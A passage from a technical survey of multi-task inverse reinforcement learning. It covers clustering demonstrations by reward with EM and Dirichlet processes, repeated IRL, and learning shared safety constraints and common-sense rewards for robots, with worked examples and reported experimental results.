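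Unlike the first case, the second has two good routes, left and right, and the learner has to choose between them according to the flags. Gleave and Habryka suspect that the failure in the second case is related to mode collapse, a known problem in which adversarially trained networks tend to reproduce only one of several patterns in their data. Neither case could show whether sharing helps, because the first was too easy and the underlying method failed on the second.

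They also found that the reward network often overfitted to the policy trained alongside it. Even when that policy performed well, training a new policy on the same reward failed from most random starting points. Such a reward lacks the main advantage of IRL over copying behaviour.

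## Sorting demonstrations into groups that share a reward

A Gaussian shared prior has one peak, at the average task. That suits owners who differ by degree, but not owners who fall into distinct groups. Suppose a table stands in the middle of the hall, and half the owners want the robot to pass it on the left and half on the right. If $\theta$ measures how much an owner prefers left, with $\theta=2$ for the first half and $\theta=-2$ for the second, a Gaussian fitted to these owners has mean 0 and variance 4. It therefore peaks at an owner who doesn't care which side the robot takes, even though every owner does care.

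A prior with the wrong shape also wastes evidence. If one demonstration yields an estimate of 1 with noise variance 1, the shrinkage factor under the Gaussian prior is $1/(1+4)=0.2$, and the revised estimate is 0.8. If the prior instead allows only 2 and −2, the revised estimate is 1.93. This is because an estimate of 1 is $e^4\approx55$ times as likely when the true value is 2 as when it is −2, so the owner wants left with probability 98%.

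To use a prior like this, the robot has to find out which demonstrations belong together and which reward explains each group. If the demonstrations were labeled, it could run IRL on each group separately, but labels are often missing. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who goes to the shop carefully one day and rushes to a meeting the next.

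### Alternating between groups and rewards

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm for fitting a model when some of the data are missing, in this case the group labels. The user sets the number of groups $K$. Each group $k$ has a reward function $r_k$ and a share $\rho_k$ of the demonstrations, both initialised at random. The algorithm then repeats two steps.

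The E step computes the probability that demonstration $D_m$ belongs to each group:

$$z_{mk}=\frac{\rho_k\,P(D_m\mid r_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\rho_j\,P(D_m\mid r_j)}$$

The M step treats these probabilities as weights and refits the groups to all $M$ demonstrations:

$$\rho_k=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_{mk},\qquad r_k=\arg\max_r\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_{mk}\log P(D_m\mid r)$$

The second formula is ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL with weighted demonstrations. If two groups have equal shares and a demonstration is twice as likely under the first as under the second, it counts as two thirds of a demonstration for the first group and one third for the second. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use the exponential behaviour model and improve the rewards by gradient ascent, but the M step can use other IRL methods instead.

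The first test of the algorithm used a 5-by-5 grid with puddles. Five of the twelve demonstrations came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who walked straight through them. With $K=5$, the algorithm found the two correct policies, and the other three were copies of these. It sorted the unambiguous demonstrations correctly and split the ambiguous ones between groups.

The shared prior consists of $K$ spikes, one at each $r_k$, with heights $\rho_k$. Demonstrations are pooled completely within a group and not at all between groups. For a new demonstration, Bayes' rule turns the heights into probabilities $p_k$, and the robot then acts optimally for the merged reward $\sum_k p_k r_k$. Averaging rewards is justified here because the expected total reward of any policy is linear in the reward function, so the best policy for the merged reward also has the highest expected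 reward when the robot is unsure which group the owner belongs to. With probabilities of 98% and 2%, the robot goes left round the table. With even probabilities, the merged reward is the same for both sides, and the robot can do no better than pick one.

In a second test, one person drove a simulated car on a busy highway in four styles, which differed in whether the driver avoided or sought collisions and whether the driver minded going off-road. The new demonstration was in the style of the "student", who avoids collisions but doesn't mind going off-road. Judged by the student's own reward, clustering with $K=6$ led to better driving than learning from the new demonstration alone or lumping all the demonstrations together. Unlike the experiments with the 2011 hierarchical model, this test compares clustering with both no pooling and complete pooling, but it covers only one style of new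 driver.

Researchers have also used EM clustering to sort students into subtypes by their behaviour. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) points out that this application, like most work on multiple intentions, handles only discrete states, in this case described by 17 features.

### Leaving the number of groups open

A designer rarely knows how many kinds of owner there are. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim (2012) use a Dirichlet process so that they don't have to fix the number in advance. The process is a prior over how demonstrations divide into groups, unlike the Dirichlet distribution in the hierarchical model, which is over state rewards. One way to construct it is to give $K$ groups random shares from a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to $\alpha/K$, and let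 $K$ go to infinity. Only finitely many groups can contain any of the $M$ demonstrations, so an algorithm doesn't need to represent the others.

Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, explains the same prior with the standard analogy of a Chinese restaurant with unlimited tables, where customers are demonstrations and tables are groups. Each arriving customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people there, or takes an empty table with probability proportional to $\alpha$. The order of arrival does not affect the probability of a seating plan, so the demonstrations are exchangeable. With $\alpha=1$, the expected number of groups before seeing the demonstrations' contents is about 2.8 for nine demonstrations and 5.2 for a hundred.

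Every new group draws its reward from a base prior $P_0(r)$. Combining the seating rule with the behaviour model gives the assignment rule:

$$P(z_m=k\mid\text{rest})\;\propto\;\begin{cases} n_k\,P(D_m\mid r_k) & \text{for an existing group } k\\[4pt] \alpha\displaystyle\int P(D_m\mid r)\,P_0(r)\,dr & \text{for a new group}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_m$ is the group of demonstration $m$, and $n_k$ is the number of *other* demonstrations in group $k$. A demonstration is therefore more likely to join a larger group, but one that fits none of the existing rewards can start its own group.

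The integral has no simple formula, because each reward requires solving a decision problem. Choi and Kim use a Metropolis–Hastings sampler that avoids computing it. Each round has two steps:

1. For every demonstration, propose a group using only the group sizes and $\alpha$. If the proposal is a new group, draw its reward from $P_0$. Accept the move with probability $\min\{1,\,P(D_m\mid r^*)/P(D_m\mid r)\}$, where $r^*$ is the proposed group's reward and $r$ the current one.
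2. For every group, propose a small change to its reward, $r_k^*=r_k+\tfrac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla\log f(r_k)+\tau\epsilon$. Here $f$ is the base prior times the likelihood of the group's demonstrations, $\tau$ sets the step size, and $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. Accept or reject the change by the usual Metropolis–Hastings rule, which corrects for the uphill bias of the proposals.

The sampler changes one assignment or one reward at a time, so a poor guess for one demonstration doesn't spoil good guesses for the others, as it would with joint weights. It also avoids running a full IRL algorithm for every group in every round. In a gridworld with ten demonstrations per reward function, it converged much faster than EM. It is probably weakest at opening new groups. With many features, a reward drawn from $P_0$ without regard to the data will rarely fit, so the sampler may need many attempts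 to open a group needed to explain the data.

The designer fixes the base prior, including its mean and variance, so the model learns from the source tasks only a list of rewards and how common each one is. When a demonstration starts a new group, the model infers its reward without any information from the other demonstrations, even if every owner in every group hates lava. The hierarchical model would learn this shared dislike, but it does not group the tasks.

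### The prior for a new demonstration

Once the sampler has sorted $M$ demonstrations, one sample of groups and rewards gives the following prior for the next:

$$P(r)=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{\alpha+M}\,\delta(r-r_k)+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+M}\,P_0(r)$$

Here $\delta(r-r_k)$ is a spike at $r_k$. The last term puts some weight on rewards that nobody has shown before, so an unusual owner is less likely to be forced into a known group.

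With $\alpha=1$ and nine demonstrations, six in a "left" group and three in a "right" group, the prior weights for the next demonstration are 0.6 for left, 0.3 for right and 0.1 for a new reward. If that demonstration is twice as likely under the right group's reward as under the left group's, multiplying the prior weights by the relative likelihoods gives $0.6\times1=0.6$ for left and $0.3\times2=0.6$ for right. If its average likelihood under rewards drawn from $P_0$ equals its likelihood under the left group's reward, the final probabilities are 46% for left, 46% for right and 8% for a new reward.

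In longer demonstrations, the evidence from the actions outweighs the group sizes. If each action is on average 10% more likely under the right group's reward, forty actions give a likelihood ratio of $1.1^{40}\approx45$, far more than the larger group's 2-to-1 advantage.

Choi and Kim average this calculation over many samples and return the mean reward. To save time, they replace $P_0$ with a point mass at $\hat r$, the most probable reward given the new demonstration alone. This tends to overestimate the probability that the demonstration came from a new reward, because $\hat r$ usually explains the demonstration much better than a typical draw from $P_0$ would.

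### Why the correct number of groups did worst

Choi and Kim compared their method with EM clustering and with separate Bayesian inference for each demonstration. Their first test used an 8-by-8 gridworld with three random reward functions. With few demonstrations per reward, neither clustering method could sort them well, and both did about as well as separate inference. With more data, both did better than separate inference. Clustering thus helps only when there is enough data to identify the groups, so it may offer little help when demonstrations are scarcest.

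The second experiment used a simulated three-lane highway. One driver preferred the left lane, high speed and no collisions. Another preferred the right lane, also with high speed and no collisions, and a third preferred low speed and hitting other cars. Each supplied three demonstrations of 40 steps. Choi and Kim then tested each method on new demonstrations from a randomly chosen driver. The table gives expected value differences, averaged over ten data sets, with standard errors.

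| Method | Groups found | Loss on the nine demonstrations | Loss on new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inference | – | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.41 ± 0.00 |
| EM, at most 3 groups | 2.2 | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 4.14 ± 0.88 |
| EM, at most 6 groups | 3.1 | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 0.82 ± 0.53 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform base prior | 3.3 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.32 ± 0.04 |
| Dirichlet process, normal base prior | 3.1 | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.30 ± 0.04 |

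The row for separate inference is the cleanest comparison for the Dirichlet process, since both methods use Bayesian inference but only the Dirichlet process shares data. Sharing cut the loss by about a third on the original demonstrations and by about a quarter on new ones. These gains are moderate, at two to three standard errors.

EM with the correct cap of three lost nearly nine times as much as separate inference. It averaged 2.2 groups, so at least four of the ten runs must have ended with fewer than three. In those runs, drivers with different preferences had to share a reward. If the driver who seeks collisions is grouped with one who avoids them, for example, their opposite preferences partly cancel, and the resulting policy suits neither.

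Choi and Kim blame local optima. EM only improves on its current solution, so it can get stuck at one that no small change improves. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, give an example in which EM sorts points into three well-separated clouds. One centre settles midway between two neighbouring clouds while the other two centres share the third cloud. Moving one of those two across the gap would improve the fit, but the first part of the move makes it worse. They also proved that, from random starting points, the probability of ending at a bad solution approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of clouds grows.

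Spare groups make this less likely. Suppose the data form three equally large clouds and each starting centre is a randomly chosen data point. Three centres cover all three clouds only 22% of the time, while six do so 74% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that a version of EM finds the $m$ true clouds with high probability if they are far enough apart and the number of centres is at least on the order of $m \log m$. Xu, Hsu and Maleki (2018), in *Benefits of over-parameterization with EM*, had similarly found that letting EM estimate the shares of two clouds helps it avoid bad solutions, even when the user already knows those shares.

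These theorems concern Gaussian clouds rather than reward functions, but the highway results follow the same pattern. With a cap of six groups, EM found 3.1 on average and its loss fell by four fifths, though the large standard error suggests that a few runs still went badly. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, who designed the method, allowed spare groups in both of their clustering experiments (five groups for two experts and six for four drivers), so the cap of three is a harsher test than theirs. A user of EM should treat $K$ as an upper limit and set it higher than the number of groups they expect.

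In Choi and Kim's last experiment, four players with different styles each recorded three runs of the video game *Mario Bros*. EM's groups did not match the players, even after 100 restarts. The Dirichlet process's groups matched them except for two runs: it put one of the coin collector's runs with those of an all-round expert and gave one of the enemy killer's runs a group of its own. The rewards it learned also made sense. For example, the reward for the coin collector's group had a weight of 1.00 on collecting coins and −0.81 on killing enemies.

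### What the number of groups means

The Dirichlet process found five groups for the four *Mario* players and slightly more than three for the highway drivers. Dirichlet process mixtures commonly produce extra groups like these. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) fitted such a mixture to data from a single normal distribution and proved that the posterior probability that there is just one group goes to zero as the amount of data grows. In simulations with up to 10,000 data points, *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) found that the model tends to add small extra groups.

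For reward inference, this matters less than merging, because a run in an unnecessary group of its own only loses the benefit of sharing, whereas a run in the wrong group is assigned someone else's reward. But the number of groups is not a reliable count of the kinds of people, because the owners may not fall into distinct kinds. If their wants vary smoothly, any grouping divides the range arbitrarily and treats everyone within a group as identical.

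### Splitting one demonstration into subgoals

Both clustering methods assume that the reward stays the same throughout a demonstration. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption and use a Dirichlet process to sort the individual steps of a demonstration into groups, each with its own subgoal. The reward for a subgoal is a positive constant at one state and zero everywhere else.

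Explaining a demonstration with several subgoals helps when the task ends where it began. Suppose a robot leaves its charger, visits the bathroom and comes back, and the state records only its position. A reward in the bathroom explains the trip out but not the return, and a reward at the charger explains only the return. A subgoal in the bathroom followed by one at the charger explains the whole trip.

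The method also needs little computation when the demonstrator visits only a small part of a large environment. Michini restricts subgoals to states that the demonstrator visited, so the program can solve one decision problem for each of these states in advance and reuse the solutions during sampling. In one experiment, a person moved a switched-off quadrotor helicopter through the air by hand. The method reduced the movement to four subgoals, and a working quadrotor then flew through them.

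Subgoals describe what one person pursues at different moments and don't carry information from one person to another, so the method does not by itself learn a prior shared across tasks. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) continues this line of work. It uses a parametric function of the observations to weight $K$ intentions at each step. The model treats the intentions at different steps as independent given the observations, so scoring a demonstration of $n$ steps takes on the order of $nK$ evaluations.

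### Clustering in larger problems

Later methods combine the Dirichlet process with more flexible IRL. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) pairs it with maximum entropy IRL. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to represent an unknown number of nonlinear rewards.

Continuous control remains difficult. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) tried a later version of Michini's method on simulated robots with 30,000 recorded steps. Solving the decision problem inside the sampler would have taken about 50 hours per round. A faster version without planning put everything into a single group on two of the five robots and did little better on the rest. Choi and Kim's method also has to solve a decision problem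 for every reward it proposes, though it sorts whole demonstrations and this experiment did not test it directly.

Mone and colleagues also tested Ess-InfoGAIL, which trains neural networks to imitate several kinds of behaviour and needs the number of kinds in advance. They scored how well its groups matched the true ones, from 0 to 1. For a robot arm with six possible goals, the score was 0.90 with six groups, 0.74 with three and 0.62 with twelve. Extra groups make this method less accurate, unlike EM. Mone and colleagues explain that Ess-InfoGAIL has to use every group, whereas EM can leave some as copies of others.

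One method groups the demonstrations before inferring any rewards. A neural network turns each demonstration into a vector, so that similar behaviour gives nearby vectors. A clustering algorithm then finds the groups without needing the number of groups in advance, and ordinary IRL learns a reward for each. With 100 demonstrations of each kind, the groups matched the true ones perfectly on three of the five robots tested.

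On another arm with six goals, the method found twelve groups, because the arm could reach each goal with its elbow up or down. Mone and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a user can then choose the elbow position. It is a drawback for inferring what someone wants, because each group's reward also penalised the other elbow position, while the true reward depended only on the distance to the goal. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst), these rewards were 0.71 from the true reward, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each goal lowered this figure to 0.54, but this requires knowing which groups share a goal.

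## One hidden reward or constraint common to every task

Unlike clustering, some methods carry over preferences that all the groups share, such as not wanting the robot to break a plate. These methods split each task's reward into a part that changes from task to task and a part that never changes. Usually the designer writes the changing part, such as "take the laundry to the bedroom", and the robot infers only the common part.

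### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward in task $t$ as

$$Y_t=\theta_*+R_t$$

Here $\theta_*$ is what a person cares about in everything they do, such as staying healthy and obeying the law, and $R_t$ is their current goal, such as getting coffee. The learner knows $R_t$ and how the environment works, but not $\theta_*$. All tasks have the same states and actions.

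In the terms of the five-homes example, this is complete pooling of one part of the reward. Once the learner subtracts the known differences between tasks, no variance between them remains, so every demonstration from every task counts fully towards $\theta_*$.

The learner has to know $R_t$ because demonstrations depend only on the sum. For any function $g$,

$$(\theta_*+g)+(R_t-g)=\theta_*+R_t$$

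If both parts were unknown, the learner could move any preference from one to the other without changing its predictions, so no amount of data would be enough to tell which preferences are permanent.

Varying $R_t$ reveals $\theta_*$, much as varying a price reveals how much a buyer values something. Suppose the owner's dislike of the robot passing the vase is 0.3. If passing the vase gains nothing, the owner steers the robot around it, which any dislike above zero would explain. If a second task adds a bonus of 0.5 for passing, the owner steers the robot past the vase. If a third task adds only 0.25, the owner steers the robot around it again. The dislike must therefore lie between 0.25 and 0.5.

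Amin and colleagues turn this into a binary search over all states at once. They assume the learner can choose both the environment and the task reward. In every state except one reference state, one action stays put and the other moves to the reference state, where the total reward is zero. The person stays in state $s$ if $\theta_*(s)+R_t(s)$ is positive and leaves if it is negative. A demonstration that covers every state therefore shows, for each state, whether $\theta_*(s)$ is above or below $-R_t(s)$. If the values of $\theta_*$ lie between −1 and 1, and the learner always tests the midpoint of each state's remaining interval, its error after $n$ tasks is at most $2^{-n}$ regardless of the number of states, so seven tasks bring the error below 0.01.

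Varying the tasks also removes most of the ambiguity of ordinary IRL. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and colleagues prove that two versions of $\theta_*$ lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant.

A learner can choose where a demonstration starts and ends, as the algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) does to reduce its uncertainty about a constraint. This is more realistic than redesigning the environment, since nobody can rebuild a flat so that every location has an exit to the same reference state.

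### When the learner cannot choose its tasks

In the second setting, tasks arrive in any order, and an adversary may pick them. The robot proposes a policy for each task. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than $\varepsilon$, the owner counts a mistake and demonstrates the optimal behaviour.

The robot keeps an ellipsoid of candidates for $\theta_*$, which has $d$ unknown weights, and acts as if the ellipsoid's centre $c_t$ were correct. Let $x^*$ and $x$ be the (normalised) feature totals of the owner's policy and the robot's. After a mistake, the robot knows two things:

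$$(\theta_*+R_t)\cdot(x^*-x)>\varepsilon,\qquad (c_t+R_t)\cdot(x^*-x)\le 0$$

The first says that the owner's policy is better under the true reward, and the second that the robot's policy looked at least as good under its own estimate. Subtracting them removes $R_t$:

$$(\theta_*-c_t)\cdot(x^*-x)>\varepsilon$$

So $\theta_*$ lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The robot discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. Each cut reduces the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$, and no cut removes candidates within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\theta_*$ in every weight. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

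$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

This bound is on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$. With ten weights and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it allows about 1,065 mistakes in the worst case, which is a lot to ask of an owner. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes. Their adversary asks about one weight at a time and sets $R_t$ so that the learner can do little better than guess. When the learner chose the tasks, one demonstration could answer such a question for every state at once, so the number of tasks did not depend on $d$.

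The bound limits the total number of mistakes but does not guarantee that the robot ever learns $\theta_*$. If every task is the same, the robot makes one mistake, copies the demonstration from then on and learns nothing more. It may make another mistake when a different task arrives, but that mistake counts towards the same limit.

### A baseline that tasks can depart from

Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, loosen the assumption. A demonstrator has a baseline reward $r_b$ for each state, and each task's reward $r_i$ comes from a distribution around it. The designer does not supply the task-specific part. The method learns the baseline and all the task rewards together by minimising

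$$\sum_i\Big[-\log P(D_i\mid r_i)+L(r_i,r_b)\Big]$$

where $L$ penalises differences between the two rewards. This resembles Gleave and Habryka's penalty, and a squared $L$ would again amount to a Gaussian prior.

Li and Burdick expect tasks to differ at only a few key states, such as the destination, which suits the Huber loss better than a squared penalty. The Huber loss is quadratic for differences up to 1 and linear beyond that. Suppose a state is the goal in one task, with a reward of 10, and has a reward of 0 in nine others. With those rewards held fixed, a squared penalty puts the baseline at their mean, 1. The Huber loss puts it at 0.11, so one task's goal has little effect on the baseline shared with the others.

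The first test used simulated hilly terrain, where each task had its own destination but the same cost of crossing the ground. Li and Burdick varied the number of tasks from 1 to 16 and the demonstrations per task from 1 to 10. Sharing across tasks made the learned rewards correlate much better with the true ones. The Huber loss did best on average, while a penalty based on entropy did very badly, so the form of sharing matters.

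They also applied the method to people with spinal cord injuries who shifted their weight in instructed directions while sitting on a force sensor. The correlation between the recovered reward and an ideal one ranged from −0.39 to 0.50, and many values were near zero or negative. This is poor evidence that the method works outside simulation.

### Learning a rule from the routes nobody takes

Some common preferences are closer to strict rules than to preferences that can be traded off against other goals. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer a set of forbidden states that applies to every task. They assume that the learner knows each task's cost function, such as the length of the route, and that the demonstrator takes the lowest-cost permitted route. Any lower-cost route must therefore pass through a forbidden state. If the owner always steers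 around the study although the way through it is shorter, something in the study is off limits.

A route that scores better than the demonstration shows only that *at least one* of its cells is forbidden. The method therefore samples many such routes and searches for a set of forbidden cells that includes at least one cell from each of them and none from any demonstration.

A 5-by-5 grid has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256 when the learner used only the cells known to be safe, and to 3 when it also used the higher-reward routes that the demonstrator did not take. No further task could separate the last three, because no higher-reward route passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

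Chou and colleagues assume known costs for the same reason that Amin and colleagues assume a known $R_t$. If the costs were also unknown, the learner could not tell whether the demonstrator took a detour to satisfy the constraint or to serve their own goal. The main practical limit of Chou and colleagues' method is its grid, which becomes unmanageable when a constraint depends on many variables.

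### One constraint player and many policy players

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, replace the grid with a neural network and the search for cheaper routes with reinforcement learning. A constraint is a cost function $c(s,a)$ whose expected total along a trajectory must stay below a limit. Let $J(\pi,f)$ be the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$. With $K$ tasks, known rewards $r^k$ and expert policies $\pi_E^k$, the learner solves a game:

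$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K\ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)\Big]$$

Each policy player maximises task reward without violating $c$. The constraint player chooses $c$ to penalise the policies more than the experts. The multiplier $\lambda^k$ is the weight on violations in task $k$, and it rises while that task's policy exceeds the limit.

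The algorithm solves the game in rounds:

1. It restricts the candidates to constraints that all the experts satisfy.
2. For each task, it trains a policy to maximise the task reward under the current constraint.
3. It picks a new constraint that gives high costs to what the trained policies do and low costs to what the experts do, using data from all the tasks.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, and keeps the constraint that does best on validation data.

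In practice, the constraint network learns to output 1 for the policies' states and −1 for the experts'.

Learning a constraint from a single task tends to forbid far too much. Suppose the owner only ever shows the robot how to take laundry from the bathroom to the bedroom. Policies usually train with a bonus for acting randomly, so they have some chance of reaching any state, including the kitchen, where the owner never went. The constraint player can therefore separate the policy from the owner's demonstrations by forbidding the kitchen and everywhere else the owner did not go. This constraint fits the demonstrations but is useless for a robot that has to fetch a cup from the kitchen.

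Adding a second task, in which the owner fetches a cup, corrects this because the constraint player can no longer penalise the kitchen without also penalising an expert. As the tasks become more varied, the experts demonstrate more of the allowed behaviour. The constraint then forbids only behaviour that would have earned more reward in some task but that no expert chose in any of them.

### How many tasks would identify the constraint

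Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the experts determine the true constraint $c^*$ up to scale. There must be as many distinct expert policies as there are state–action pairs. Each policy must be optimal and exactly at the constraint's limit, so that it would have earned more reward without the constraint, and none may be a mixture of the others. In their argument, each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it visits each state–action pair. The experts' points lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe policies, and enough independent points fix that boundary.

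The lemma as printed does not account for an unknown additive constant in $c^*$. It recovers $c^*$ from the differences between the experts' visit frequencies, and because every policy's frequencies sum to one, these differences cannot determine the constant. The learner can determine it by also using the assumption that each expert's total cost equals the known limit.

Even with that repair, the condition requires 400 suitable experts for a 10-by-10 maze with four directions of movement, one for each state–action pair. With continuous states, it requires infinitely many. Kim and colleagues call the condition strong and argue that identifying the constraint everywhere is the wrong goal.

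A robot mainly needs a constraint that works for the tasks it is likely to meet. If tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, a constraint that would wrongly rule out the expert's behaviour in more than 10% of them has a probability of at most $0.9^K$ of being consistent with $K$ observed experts. With 1,000 candidate constraints, 94 tasks are enough to be 95% sure that all such constraints have been ruled out. Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee of this general type for average reward and average safety on new tasks. The number of tasks it requires grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks from outside the distribution, and the average violation can be low even when a rare task has a serious one.

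### A maze with invisible walls

The experiments use a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant". In two single-task tests, the ant had to keep below a speed limit or stay on one side of a line, and the learner knew the general form of the rule. After ten rounds, the error in the learned limit was 0.006 for speed and 0.000 for position, compared with 0.246 and 0.311 for a baseline adapted from Chou and colleagues' method. The comparison isn't quite fair to the original method, because Kim and colleagues replaced its sampling of whole trajectories, which is infeasible for trajectories of more than 1,000 steps, with a search over policies.

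The multi-task test placed the ant in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal along the right-hand edge and two starting points. The learner received demonstrations of all ten tasks but was not shown the walls. After one round, its policies matched the experts in reward and violations, and with more rounds the constraint network recovered approximately the whole maze.

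A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking the average or maximum of their outputs didn't work either. If only one of the ten experts crosses a cell, the other nine networks may forbid it, and then so do the average and the maximum. Pooling the data before fitting the constraint lets that one expert show that the cell is safe.

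The result is good evidence that varied tasks tighten a constraint, but the learner had seen all ten goals, so it doesn't measure performance on a new goal. The control problem was also easier than it sounds, because a planner chose a path on a 10-by-10 grid and ready-made controllers walked the ant in each direction.

### What the shared constraint leaves out

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a constraint common to all tasks cannot always be expressed as one common penalty, even when the learner knows every task's reward. Suppose the owner allows the robot to pass the nursery on at most half of its runs. If passing gives a reward of 1, the best permitted policy is to pass on exactly half. A penalty per pass makes that policy optimal only if it is exactly 1, since with a smaller penalty the robot should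 always pass and with a larger one it should never pass. In a task where passing gives a reward of 2, the penalty must be 2, so no single penalty works for both tasks.

IRL with known task rewards and one shared penalty learned unsafe policies in Lindner and colleagues' gridworlds, which limited how often the agent could visit certain cells. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each task its own multiplier $\lambda^k$, so the tasks share a rule about what to penalize, but the size of the penalty varies by task.

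The rule may also be less permanent than it looks. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show that Kim and colleagues' method recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, which can be many more than the failure states. A careful driver never hits a tree, but also never drives towards one too fast to stop. Demonstrations can't distinguish a rule against hitting trees from a rule against both, because the same policies are optimal under either.

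Whether failure is unavoidable from a given state depends on the machine. Qadri and colleagues trained the method on about 200 navigation tasks with a simulated car and a round obstacle. For an agile car, the learned constraint roughly matched the obstacle. For a car with less control over its speed and steering, it was larger. If a designer copies the constraint from a less agile robot to a more agile one, the second robot will avoid places where it would be safe. They suggest learning constraints from several machines and forbidding only the states that are forbidden for all of them.

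### Common sense for a robot arm

A strict rule is a poor way to express "don't waste electricity", since a robot has to use some. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, therefore return to a sum of two rewards. Task $t$ has a known reward $\bar r_t$, and all tasks share an unknown "common-sense" reward. A network $f_\theta$ learns the shared part by adversarial IRL, in which a discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert:

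$$D_t(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp\big(f_\theta(s,a,s')+\bar r_t(s,a,s')\big)}{\exp\big(f_\theta(s,a,s')+\bar r_t(s,a,s')\big)+\pi_t(a\mid s)}$$

Each task has its own policy $\pi_t$, trained on the reward $\bar r_t+f_\theta$. Since the discriminator already contains the task reward $\bar r_t$, the network $f_\theta$ only has to learn what that reward leaves out.

The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. Glazer and colleagues designed two simple common-sense rewards that did not depend on the task. One favoured moving the end of the arm at a speed of about 0.8, and the other favoured actions with a total size of about 3.

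They first learned the speed reward from 60,000 demonstrations of a single job, reaching past a wall. The policy trained alongside the reward learned the right speed, but a policy trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even on the same job with the same target. The learned reward's correlation with the true one was only 0.18.

Gleave and Habryka had run into the same problem with mountain car. A likely reason is that the network is only trained to separate the expert from the *current* policy. Once that policy moves at the right speed, training no longer requires the network to penalize slow movement, but a fresh policy starts at the wrong speed and needs that penalty to learn.

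Glazer and colleagues next varied the target within one job, using five targets with 10,000 demonstrations each. Fresh policies then reached 82–93% of the desired speed on new targets. More data can't explain the improvement, since the total fell from 60,000 demonstrations to 50,000. When the reward was used for a different job, however, the figure dropped to 20–50%. In a later test, training without any common-sense reward achieved about 40%, so the learned reward contributed little or nothing on the different job.

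Finally, they learned the reward from six jobs with five targets each and tested it on a job that was not among them:

| Reward used for training | Speed | Success | Action size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Whole reward learned by multi-task IRL | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |
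| Task reward and learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |

The learned reward closed about 76% of the gap in speed and 86% of the gap in action size. Its correlation with the true reward on the new task was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. Multi-task IRL without the split did worse than ignoring common sense, even though it also had demonstrations of the new task.

These results are strong, but the case was favourable because the common-sense reward was identical in every job, each version depended on a single quantity, and the learner knew the task rewards exactly.

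### When the known task reward is wrong

All methods with a known task reward assume that it is correct, but designers do get simple rewards wrong, for example by overvaluing speed. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the main task "often quite easy to encode", and Glazer and colleagues argue that a designer can easily write a reward for taking out the garbage.

Suppose the true reward in task $t$ is $\theta_*+R_t+e_t$, where $e_t$ is the designer's error. The learner still tries to explain the behaviour with $\theta+R_t$. If the error is the same function $e$ in every task, the best explanation is

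$$\theta=\theta_*+e$$

The designer has moved a preference out of the task part, so the learner puts it in the shared part, which then contains the whole error. This is the earlier identity with $g=e$.

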